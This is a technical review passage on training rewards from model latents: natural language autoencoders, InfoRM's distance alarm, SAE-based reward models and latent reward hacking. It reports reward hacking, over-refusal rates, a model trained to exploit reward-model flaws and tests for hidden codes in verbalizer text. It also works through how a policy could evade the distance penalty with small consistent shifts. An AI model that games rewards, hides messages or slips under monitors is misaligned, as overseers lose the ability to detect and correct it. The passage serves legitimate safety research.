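They now prevent it with a warm start, a round of ordinary supervised training before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage cut off at a random point and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the list. During reinforcement learning, the verbalizer is the policy, the text it writes is the latent, and reconstruction is the reward. A separate KL penalty keeps the text readable by discouraging the verbalizer from moving away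 from the way it wrote after the warm start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the average squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the mean. The gains slowed as training went on, because FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

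### Whether the descriptions improved along with the reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the descriptions' quality separately. They built five tests in which they could tell in advance what an activation should contain. Scores on these tests rose with FVE for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%. Meanwhile, writing quality declined steadily, and the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat.

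The decline in writing quality was partly due to the logarithm that the researchers had applied to the reconstruction error in the reward. When they removed it in informal experiments, training was slower, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA produced the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok". Claims about a passage's theme were more often right than claims about names, quotations or other details. Claims were also more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

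To test whether the reward favours true claims, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The reward therefore favours true claims somewhat, but the pattern was noisy for individual passages and too weak to reduce the rate of false claims over training.

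They also checked whether the verbalizer was hiding a code in its word choice or the order of its points, since rewriting a description would then ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French all lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Most of the useful information was therefore in the ordinary meaning of the words, even though the descriptions were often partly false.

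*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests claims by reversing them instead of deleting them. It rescales the cosine between the reconstruction and the original so that chance scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1:

r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor).

A claim's "grounding" is how much r̃ drops when the claim is flipped. If the floor is 0.2 and flipping a claim lowers the cosine from 0.80 to 0.72, r̃ falls from 0.75 to 0.65, so the grounding is 0.10. The paper notes that reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false. For instance, the reconstructor may have learned that the verbalizer names that chronicle whenever the text concerns Korean history.

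An NLA can be useful despite these errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit what it believed were flaws in reward models. Investigators with an NLA could find this root cause of the model's quirks without access to its training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The result depended on the layer, since an NLA trained on a later one described individual quirks but never mentioned reward models.

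A high FVE is weak evidence that an NLA's descriptions would reflect such a change in a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that NLAs trained on one model also work on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss of FVE. If fine-tuning changes only a small part of each activation, an NLA can reconstruct most of the variance from a description that omits the change.

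### Usefulness can fall while reconstruction improves

Bazzani and Mossing tracked how useful NLA descriptions were over a longer period of training. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations of GRPO. The twelve runs covered four versions of the method, with three random seeds each.

Their tests check whether a description reveals something specific. In the mathematics test, Qwen must answer a competition problem immediately with a number, so any working has to happen internally. The NLA describes the activation just before the answer, and a judge model decides whether any of five descriptions mentions a technique Qwen could plausibly have used. In the historical-period test, the descriptions must reveal whether a prose excerpt dates from 1700–1780, 1780–1860 or 1860–1920. Other tests cover the age of a blog's author, a secret word the model has learned to conceal, a concept the researchers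 injected into the activations, and whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer.

All the scores rose sharply over the first 100 iterations. After that, the scores for mathematics and historical period declined while the reconstruction reward kept improving. The scores for author age and misleading hints stayed about the same, and those for secret words and injected concepts kept rising for most of training. A KL penalty applied throughout training didn't prevent the decline.

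Bazzani and Mossing suggest that where scores stayed flat, the activations may not contain the information. Even Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was worse at inferring a blogger's age from the text than at identifying a historical period or a writer's native language. Where scores kept rising, they suggest that the reward favours reporting the information, but the NLA hasn't finished learning to do so.

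The lower scores suggest that the information is present but does little for reconstruction. A description has at most 150 tokens, so more helpful details can displace it. Small text latents face the same competition for space, though here the latent consists of words. If this explanation is right, the decline on the mathematics and period tests is reward hacking.

The training data could also explain the falling scores. The activations used in training came from web pages, while the two tests where scores fell used mathematics problems and old books. If reconstruction also got worse on those texts, the decline would be due more to narrow training data than to a conflict between reconstruction and usefulness. Measuring FVE on the test texts at each stage would help settle this.

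The NLA descriptions contained information that Qwen could not easily report when asked. The researchers asked Qwen about author age, historical period and native language, using 32 phrasings. For almost every phrasing, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the original text.

### Copying the context

A verbalizer could satisfy the objective by repeating the text that produced the activation, without describing the model's processing. The reconstructor is built from the same language model, so it could process the copied text and produce nearly the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion. Their NLAs sometimes quote the context, but a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce the longer training passages in full.

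Bazzani and Mossing saw more copying when they gave the verbalizer activations from twelve consecutive positions instead of one. The longest run of words its descriptions shared with the source text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. To see how much copying could achieve, they trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, while the twelve-position NLA reached about 0.8. A verbalizer could therefore get most of that score by quoting twelve tokens. The copying didn't noticeably harm the other test results, perhaps because the descriptions still had room for other content.

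### Adding a reward for true claims

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a second reward for the last 50 iterations. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and several sampled continuations, and gave it a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The total reward became

reconstruction reward + 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4.

The new term can raise or lower the reward by at most 0.0213. It still accounted for about half of the reward's variance, because descriptions of the same activation differ so little in reconstruction error. GRPO's normalization then turned these small differences into full-sized advantages.

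The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts but showed no other meaningful decline. The accuracy test used the same judge model as the reward, so it is not fully independent.

When the researchers applied a factuality reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. For a notice about a university's Korean language programme, the standard NLA invented specific universities and events. The NLA with the factuality reward wrote about an "academic event or presentation announcement" involving "Korean language or cultural participation". Under the later scoring instructions, vague claims should earn almost nothing, but the 50-iteration version still raised the judge's vagueness score slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

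### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation. Their example is a description that links an activation to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and interprets it as the model's decision to soften bad news. The link to those words identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs, so even a high score would not show that the activation does what the interpretation claims.

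If the reconstructor ignores the claim about softening bad news, the claim could be deleted, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without changing the reward. If the reconstructor does use the claim, the reward depends only on how the wording changes the reconstructed vector. A false explanation can therefore receive the same reward as a true one if it produces the same vector.

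They contrast this with tests that intervene in the model. Earlier researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The intervention would probably have exposed a wrong explanation, but reconstruction can't because it doesn't test what the model does next.

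Šekrst and Geld also read the claim-deletion results differently from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Deleting true claims affects reconstruction most, deleting related false claims affects it less, and deleting unrelated claims affects it least. This order would be expected if the reconstructor responded only to how close a claim's wording is to the content of the text. The deleted claims were also all about the text, so the experiment didn't test any claims about the model's own processing.

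Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run causal checks on some of those claims. In one, Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the change was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the completions made little sense.

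The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have promoted that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told the model that even numbers earn a reward, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it must have worked through something like the model's representation of the reward. But the original behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

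These experiments answer part of the objection by showing that the descriptions can identify states that affect behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the evidence came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the reward experiment reveals a belief, because the added vector may act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. A model could respond to such an instruction whether the original state was a belief, a representation of the task or a tendency towards a certain output.

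One proposal is to make the causal check routine. An auditor would edit a description's claim about what a state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Reconstruction would then serve as a quick first filter. Used alone as a reward, it still reinforces false claims that help identify the activation.

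### Dialogue systems that choose latents instead of words

When a policy chooses latents but its reward comes from an external measure of success, the reward doesn't depend on how well the latents encode quality. The latent space can still limit what the policy can express, or contain regions that the decoder can't decode properly.

In LaRL (2019), Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi trained a dialogue model with latent variables on human conversations, then used reinforcement learning to improve its choice of latent while keeping the decoder fixed. The reward was task success, such as giving a user the restaurant information they requested. Earlier systems that used reinforcement learning to choose words directly had often produced worse language, because the policy could increase task success at the expense of grammar. With a fixed decoder, the policy could change what the system did with less effect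 on how it wrote.

LAVA (Lubis et al., 2020) extended this approach by shaping the latent space with a VAE trained to reconstruct responses. In both systems, the latent space served as the action space and also constrained the language. Task success was both the reward and a main measure of quality, so an increase in task success couldn't reveal flaws in the measure.

### ATP-Latent rewards coherent reasoning steps

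*Beyond Imitation* (Zheng and Lee, 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematical reasoning. Its system, ATP-Latent, uses a 1-billion-parameter language model that writes part of its reasoning as latent vectors instead of words. The model samples each latent from a Gaussian that it predicts, and a second language model decodes the latents into written equations.

Zheng and Lee train this arrangement as a VAE, with a reconstruction loss on the written steps and a very small KL penalty. The "encoder" receives only the question and the earlier latents, so it has to predict the step that the decoder will write instead of compressing it. Its training also includes predicting the remaining steps and the final answer. This training therefore favors latents that encode correctness much more than training an ordinary text autoencoder does.

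During reinforcement learning, each response receives the reward

(1 + 0.1 × coherence) × correctness + 0.5 × format.

Correctness and format are each 0 or 1. Coherence is the share of decoded equations whose result appears on the left-hand side of another step or in the final answer. If the latents decode to "3 × 4 = 12" and "12 + 5 = 17", and the answer is 17, coherence is 1. It would also be 1 for "3 × 4 = 13" and "13 + 5 = 18" with the answer 18, because coherence doesn't depend on whether the arithmetic is correct. The formula reduces this problem by giving no credit for coherence when the answer is wrong.

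The coherence term can still have a large effect when every response in a group is correct. Suppose two of four correct, well-formatted responses have a coherence of 1 and the other two have a coherence of 0.5. Their rewards are 1.60 and 1.55. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, so coherence determines the entire update for that group.

Zheng and Lee measured accuracy separately on four sets of school-level mathematics problems. The table gives the averages. SIM-CoT is an earlier latent-reasoning method.

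| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words, supervised training | 54.3% | 25.4 |
| SIM-CoT | 43.6% | 9.2 |
| ATP-Latent before reinforcement learning | 45.8% | 8.2 |
| ATP-Latent, coherence and format reward only | 46.7% | 8.2 |
| ATP-Latent, full reward | 47.7% | 8.4 |
| Full reward, no VAE | 47.2% | 8.4 |

A coherence reward based on decoded latents improved results by about one point even without checking answers, though most of that gain came from a single test set. Before reinforcement learning, correct responses were already more coherent than incorrect ones, with average normalized scores of 0.26 and −0.33. That is probably why the reward worked, at least in a short run. Zheng and Lee say its benefit on their main test set came in the first 800 steps. Longer optimization could favour chains that are consistent but wrong.

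The VAE itself added only half a point, and the version without it did better on one of the four test sets. In this system, latents are the action space and the KL term is a mild constraint. Most of the reward comes from checking the answer, and a small part comes from decoded latents.

### When reasoning leaves the valid latent region

*Latent-GRPO* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a policy explores a latent space freely. (It shares its name with the method of Zhang, Ma and colleagues, which rewards responses for ending alike, but here the latents are actions.) Each latent is a weighted average of the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens. During training, random noise changes these weights so that the policy tries different reasoning paths. These latents don't come from a text autoencoder, but the policy faces a similar difficulty because it hasn't learned to process most points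 in a continuous space.

With enough noise, the reasoning drifts outside the region covered by supervised training, and the model may then keep producing output until it reaches the length limit. Applying standard GRPO directly to the latent model consistently led to collapse.

*Latent-GRPO* excludes unfinished responses when computing advantages. Suppose that two of eight responses are correct, two finish with a wrong answer and four never finish. If all the failures receive a reward of 0, the correct responses have advantages of 1.73 and the other six have −0.58. With the unfinished responses excluded, the correct ones get +1, the finished wrong ones get −1 and the unfinished ones get 0. This keeps unfinished responses from distorting the comparison between finished ones, but it doesn't directly penalize the policy for producing them.

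When two correct solutions begin differently, an ordinary language model can choose one by sampling a word. A latent policy that learns from both may instead average them, producing a vector from which neither solution can continue. *Latent-GRPO* therefore updates the first latent using only one of the correct responses. It also makes the noise strictly positive, because ordinary noise can lower the probability of a successful choice instead of raising it.

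The table gives average accuracy and reasoning length for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on four easier benchmarks and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four harder ones. Soft-GRPO is an earlier method by the two researchers who developed ATP-Latent.

| Training | Llama: accuracy | Llama: tokens | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning, supervised only | 50.5% | 20 | 27.0% | 1,309 |
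| Soft-GRPO | 50.7% | 20 | 24.4% | 1,491 |
| Latent-GRPO | 58.3% | 21 | 41.7% | 1,649 |
| Ordinary GRPO, reasoning in words | 58.0% | 94 | 37.5% | 5,466 |

Removing the positive-noise rule caused accuracy to collapse in both settings, and removing the rule for the first latent caused a milder decline. The paper doesn't report a similar test for excluding unfinished responses, so how much that step contributed is less clear.

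The researchers rewarded correct final answers and measured accuracy on separate benchmarks. A reasoning path outside the valid region could therefore earn a reward only if it still led to a correct answer. A reward computed from the latents would lack this protection, since it might give high scores in regions where nobody has checked what those scores mean.

### Latent reward hacking in video

That failure has occurred in video generation. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters, against a reward model that scores latents. A video VAE compresses each clip into a latent, the generator works on noisy versions of that latent, and the reward model scores these without decoding them into pictures. Skipping the decoding saves a lot of computation.

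The reward model's scoring head was trained on VideoDPO, a collection of video pairs in which one video is preferred to the other, and it reads features from the eighth block of the generator's own network. The experiment therefore tests a preference model built on reconstruction-trained latents, rather than a reward model trained for reconstruction. It can't show whether the VAE had discarded information about quality.

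With a fixed reward model and no safeguards, the reward rose to about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos began to blur around update 15, developed grid-like artefacts by update 24 and collapsed by update 100. Su and colleagues then added a loss that kept the generator close to real videos, and the table shows the results with this loss. The quality scores come from VBench, an automatic benchmark separate from the reward model.

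| Update | Reward | Amount of motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The generator increasingly produced nearly static videos. These also score well on consistency, so consistency scores improved as the videos got worse.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's results aren't fully consistent. In another set of results for a fixed reward model, image quality had fallen sharply to 60.01 by update 500, while the motion score had barely changed, at 67.06. A plot of a longer run with the constraint shows no clear upward trend in the reward. The collapse without safeguards is the stronger evidence.

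Su and colleagues attribute the problem to generated videos leaving the region covered by the reward model's training data. When they compared real and generated videos using the reward model's input features, only 1.3% of each sample's nearest neighbours came from the other group, yet the generated videos received uniformly high scores.

They also built reward models on different blocks of the generator. The table lists them by the number of generator updates before motion fell below a fixed threshold.

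| Block | Updates before failure | Correlation with image quality | Accuracy on new preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 850 | 0.54 | 76.4% |
| 12 | 510 | 0.43 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 420 | 0.41 | 68.2% |
| 16 | 290 | 0.37 | 71.6% |

Block 16 predicted preferences better than block 4 but failed sooner. The order of failure instead matches each reward model's correlation with image quality on generated videos. With only four reward models, this could be chance, but it makes sense that performance on the generator's own output would matter more than performance on the original preference data.

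CORE, the proposed solution, keeps training the reward model on both the generator's latest videos and real preference pairs. It also pulls the generator's features towards those of preferred real videos. After 600 updates, the motion score was 86.72 and the average of six VBench measures had risen from 81.38 to 84.05. Image quality was still lower than before training (64.40 compared with 67.91).

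A text policy would probably exploit a latent reward more slowly than a video generator. In the video experiments, gradients passed from the reward model directly into the generator and indicated how to change each latent value to raise the score. A language model trained with GRPO receives only a score for each finished response and has to find better ones by sampling. It must also produce tokens, which rules out many of the latents that a video generator could reach. But a text policy can still move towards unusual responses that the reward model was never trained to score.

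## Latents trained on preferences, latents used as alarms, and how to test one

The argument against latent rewards applies to latents trained to reproduce text. An encoder trained to predict people's preferences is under much less pressure to store wording that doesn't affect which response they choose. The problem may therefore be the reconstruction loss rather than the use of a latent to score responses. Some researchers have built reward models on this principle, and others start with reconstruction-trained features and add preference data. A latent can also serve as an alarm that detects when a policy's responses have become abnormal, without being used to judge which of them are good.

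### What InfoRM's latent has to predict

InfoRM, the preference-trained system of Miao and colleagues, uses a language model with an extra output layer as its encoder. The encoder reads a prompt and a response and outputs a Gaussian with 128 or 256 coordinates. A small network g then turns a sample z into a reward. For each pair of responses, training maximizes

log σ(g(z_chosen) − g(z_rejected)) − β (KL_chosen + KL_rejected),

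where the KL terms are the same as in a VAE. This objective is a computable bound on a simpler goal, which is to keep the information that predicts people's choice and discard the rest.

Changing the target makes a large difference when capacity is small. In the arithmetic example, the final digit accounted for about 1% of the reconstruction loss. A preference label has only two values, so a model that ignored both responses and guessed would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Information that doesn't help to predict the label only adds to the KL terms. With β at 0.1, the setting that worked best, each nat in the latent adds 0.1 to the loss. The minimum loss can't be higher than 0.69, so at that minimum the two KL terms can add up to at most 6.9 nats. Bosc and Vincent's VAEs had rates of 2 to 8 nats per document and used much of that on the opening words. InfoRM's latent is about as small,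 but storing the opening words lowers its loss only if they help to predict the preference.

The objective can't distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones. If people tend to choose longer responses, as in the WebGPT data Singhal and colleagues studied, length predicts their choice, so the objective rewards the encoder for keeping it. The bottleneck still seemed to reduce this bias. With Llama2-7B, policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained on a standard reward model.

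On held-out pairs from the two datasets used in training, InfoRM was about as accurate as the standard reward model. It did better on other benchmarks, though the gain depended on the underlying language model. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 46.9% with Llama2-7B but only from 53.9% to 54.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. TruthfulQA is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of correctness, so the results are modest evidence that InfoRM's latent holds more information about correctness than the standard model does.

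### Distance from normal responses as an alarm

Miao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 flag responses as hacked if they repeated themselves excessively, refused a harmless request or strayed from the topic. In InfoRM's latent space, the flagged responses lay far from those the model wrote before reinforcement learning, while the others stayed close. The same pattern appeared on all fifteen datasets they examined.

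The result depends on the distance metric and the encoder. Mahalanobis distance separated the groups clearly, but they overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly everything. In a standard reward model's latent space, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses.

Suppose the latents of normal responses follow a Gaussian with 128 coordinates. The squared Mahalanobis distance then has a chi-squared distribution with an average of 128, so a typical distance is about 11.3 and only 1% of normal responses exceed 13.0. Miao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the share of a policy's responses beyond such a threshold. When they trained a policy against a standard reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping the run at that point gave a policy that GPT-4 rated better than one trained with the usual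 KL penalty.

GPT-4 looked for three faults, and wrong answers weren't among them. A fluent, relevant response with a false date would have counted as normal, so these experiments don't show that the alarm responds when answers become less correct.

### Distance as a penalty

The same distance can also be used as a penalty in the reward itself, r − γD. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for a Llama2-7B policy trained with InfoRM and this penalty against four other policies, as judged by GPT-4.

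| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
| Standard reward model, KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

On the helpfulness prompts, InfoRM provided most of the benefit and the distance penalty added little. The distance penalty helped more on the harmlessness prompts, where policies trained on InfoRM alone got worse late in training. The ordinary KL penalty did badly on helpfulness. Miao and colleagues say this is because the KL penalty keeps every token's probability near its old value, whereas the distance penalty lets the policy change its wording as long as the latent stays close to familiar ones.

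Fewer responses were outliers when the penalty was on, but this is weak evidence against reward hacking because training directly reduced the distance. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence because they don't depend on the latent.

### Whether a policy could evade the penalty

Miao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to trust the penalty. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the latent's coordinates, and that the true weights lie within a known margin of the estimated ones. Subtracting a multiple of D then gives the lowest reward that any weights within that margin would assign. A policy trained on this pessimistic score gains little from errors in the weights.

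The assumption fails if the latent leaves out information that matters. When a right and a wrong answer have the same latent, no choice of weights can separate them, and both are the same distance from normal responses. The penalty then doesn't discourage the wrong answer, so the policy doesn't have to find a way around it.

A policy might also evade the penalty through small, consistent shifts. In the Gaussian example, suppose every response moves three standard deviations in the direction that raises the reward most. The typical squared distance rises from 128 to 137, so the distance rises only from 11.3 to 11.7. Natural variation in the other 127 directions hides the shift, and a typical response doesn't reach the alarm threshold of 13.0 until the shift exceeds six standard deviations. The hacked responses that GPT-4 flagged were much easier to detect than such a shift would be.

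Checking the policy's average latent would close this gap. Natural variation largely cancels over 1,000 normal responses, so their average is only about 0.36 from the centre, and a shift of three would be obvious. But this check also misses faults that don't change the latent.

Miao and colleagues trained their policies for one epoch, which may be too short for a policy to learn such shifts. Using the distance only as an alarm is safer, because the policy then receives no reward for keeping it low. There is still some selection for a low distance if developers run many experiments and keep the ones that didn't set off the alarm.

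### Putting a preference head on SAE features

SARM keeps the reconstruction loss but applies it to a language model's activations instead of to text. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3 models. They used only the last token of each sentence, where they expected to find information about the whole passage. They then froze the encoder, discarded the language model's later layers and trained a reward on 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is a weighted sum of feature strengths, Σ wᵢzᵢ, so anyone can see which features raised or lowered a score.

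The control replaces the trained SAE encoder with a random one of the same size. The table compares the two on RewardBench 2, a collection of tests for reward models, and adds GPT-4.1 for reference. "Focus" tests whether a model prefers good, relevant answers, and "ties" uses questions with several equally correct answers.

| Test | SARM | Random encoder | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 68.5 | 65.7 | 82.9 |
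| Precise instructions | 42.5 | 38.4 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics | 63.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 91.3 | 88.9 | 87.3 |
| Focus | 96.0 | 88.2 | 73.4 |
| Ties | 79.6 | 64.9 | 85.4 |
| Overall | 73.6 | 68.4 | 72.3 |

SARM's overall score shows that reconstruction-trained features can support a strong reward model. But nearly three quarters of its advantage over the random encoder comes from the focus and ties tests. On the two tests that depend most on correctness, training the SAE added 2.8 points for factuality and nothing for mathematics.

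Zhang, Shi and colleagues kept training the layers below the SAE, so the preference data could change the activations that reach it. This helps explain why even the random encoder scored 68.4. It also means a feature's meaning may have shifted since the SAE learned it.

Reading the features can reveal some weaknesses before a policy is trained. One feature with a positive weight supposedly represents ethical considerations, but it also responds to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another, labelled as calculation and programming, responds to a boxed final answer. A policy might raise its score by adding such text. The main experiments score existing responses and don't train a policy on SARM, so they can't show whether this would happen.

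Feature readings can also guide the choice of preference data. In *SAFER* (2026), Shi, Xie and colleagues scored training pairs using the safety-related SAE features that distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised a small reward model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2%. Reversing the labels of the 5% with the highest scores cut safety accuracy to 71.8% but left accuracy on ordinary chat intact. *SAFER* trained reward models on the altered data, but no policies.

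### Removing spurious features from a reward

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) work with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. One such model gave 0.973 to a step stating that x is at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. They suspect that features such as familiar phrasing or step length inflate scores like this one.

The method trains SAEs on the reward model's activations and collects steps that are mathematically wrong but score highly. A feature is suspect if its average strength on those steps differs significantly from its average on all other steps. To correct a score, the method sets the suspect feature to each of its usual values in turn, reruns the rest of the reward model, and averages the results, weighted by how common each value is. Suppose a wrong step scores 0.9 with the feature active and 0.5 without it, and the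 feature is active in 20% of all steps. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

The actual corrections were much smaller. The scores of wrong steps fell by about 0.04 on average, while those of other steps barely changed. This still changed some choices in beam search, which builds several solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Averaged over three language models and two reward models, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K.

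Beam search puts far less pressure on a reward than reinforcement learning does, because the language model never learns from the scores. Song and colleagues didn't train a policy, and a trained policy might find features their procedure missed. The selection rule could also select a feature that represents the error itself, and averaging over that feature would remove useful information.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, did train policies against a corrected reward. Their method starts with a model that has already learned to hack and compares its responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. From the differences, it trains a network to infer what reward the model had been pursuing. The inferred rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the actual ones. An SAE then splits the network's last activation h into features, using the loss

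‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(w · h − w · ĥ)²,

where w contains the weights that turn h into the reward. The first term is ordinary reconstruction and treats errors in all directions alike. The second adds a charge for errors that change the reward, which keeps the SAE from dropping a feature that matters for the reward but contributes little to the activation.

Beigi and colleagues look for features that are unusually strong on 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking. For length bias they found 22, including features for restating points, adding needless caveats and padding with lists. They trained new policies with these features removed from the reward, or with their contribution subtracted as a penalty. In the table, "true reward" means the score of a reward model treated as the truth, and "excess" is how far the proxy reward exceeds the true reward. The last column comes from a separate experiment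 on excessive caution.

| Training | True reward | Excess | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
| Hacking features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Hacking features penalized | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |

The proxy reward, which is the sum of the first two columns, falls from 5.38 for the original policy to 4.79 for the one trained with the penalty, even though the true reward rises. The original policy had therefore gained proxy reward in ways that lowered quality, and the penalty reversed some of that. These results also support InfoRM independently of its developers.

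IR³ had an advantage over InfoRM because it used labelled examples of the faults that the experiment measured. InfoRM needs no such examples. A developer who doesn't yet know how a policy will hack the reward can't supply them, and a policy trained on the corrected reward may switch to a fault that the examples don't cover. The table has only one result per method, so it doesn't show whether longer training would cause such a switch.

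### Using probes on activations as the reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to train a model to correct its own false claims. (Its method, RLFR, shares a name with the unrelated flow-matching method of Zhang, Zheng and colleagues.) The policy, Gemma-3-12B-IT, writes long factual answers. One probe finds the individual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim as likely false, the policy keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores become part of the reward.

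The probes learned from labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced by checking claims with web searches. They could then replace Gemini during training, at about one-ninetieth of the cost per scored correction. Prasad and colleagues argue that probes this simple offer fewer opportunities for reward hacking than a full reward model, which can fit the same labels in many more ways.

The probes that supply the reward read the activations of the original, frozen model as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activations, training could change those activations until the probes gave high scores to the same false claims. With a frozen model, the policy can affect the score only through what it writes, though it could still learn wording that misleads the probes.

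It could also learn to be vague, as the NLA verbalizer did under a factuality reward. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by ratings for legibility and substance, so a response with no substance gets almost no reward, however safe its claims are.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the policy making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from improvements in the rest of the answer when corrections were inserted as the policy wrote it, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system generated 32 candidate corrections for each error and used the probes to choose among them. Using a single candidate worked almost as well.

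*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes *LaSeR*, which uses a simpler internal signal. It guides reinforcement learning with a score that the model computes at the last token of its response. None of these methods shows that a text autoencoder's latent would work as well, because they use activations from models trained to predict text, and Prasad and colleagues' probes also learned from checked facts.

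### A test procedure for a latent reward

A developer can run four inexpensive tests on a proposed latent reward before training a policy on it.

One test is to sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and fit a regression that predicts the reward from surface features. These features are length and word overlap with the reference, or with the prompt if there is no reference. The regression compares responses only within the same prompt, as GRPO does. A good prediction isn't a failure by itself, since BLEU measures only surface features and sometimes works. It counts against the reward if the variation that the regression leaves unexplained doesn't track quality.

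Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that, within prompts, the reward has a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings of quality, which looks useful. Its correlation with the regression's surface score is 0.90, and that surface score has a correlation of 0.40 with quality. The correlation between reward and quality with the surface held constant is

(0.38 − 0.90 × 0.40) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.40²)) = 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05.

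The latent therefore adds almost nothing to a count of words and overlaps. If the first correlation had been 0.50 instead of 0.38, the result would have been 0.35, and the latent would have passed.

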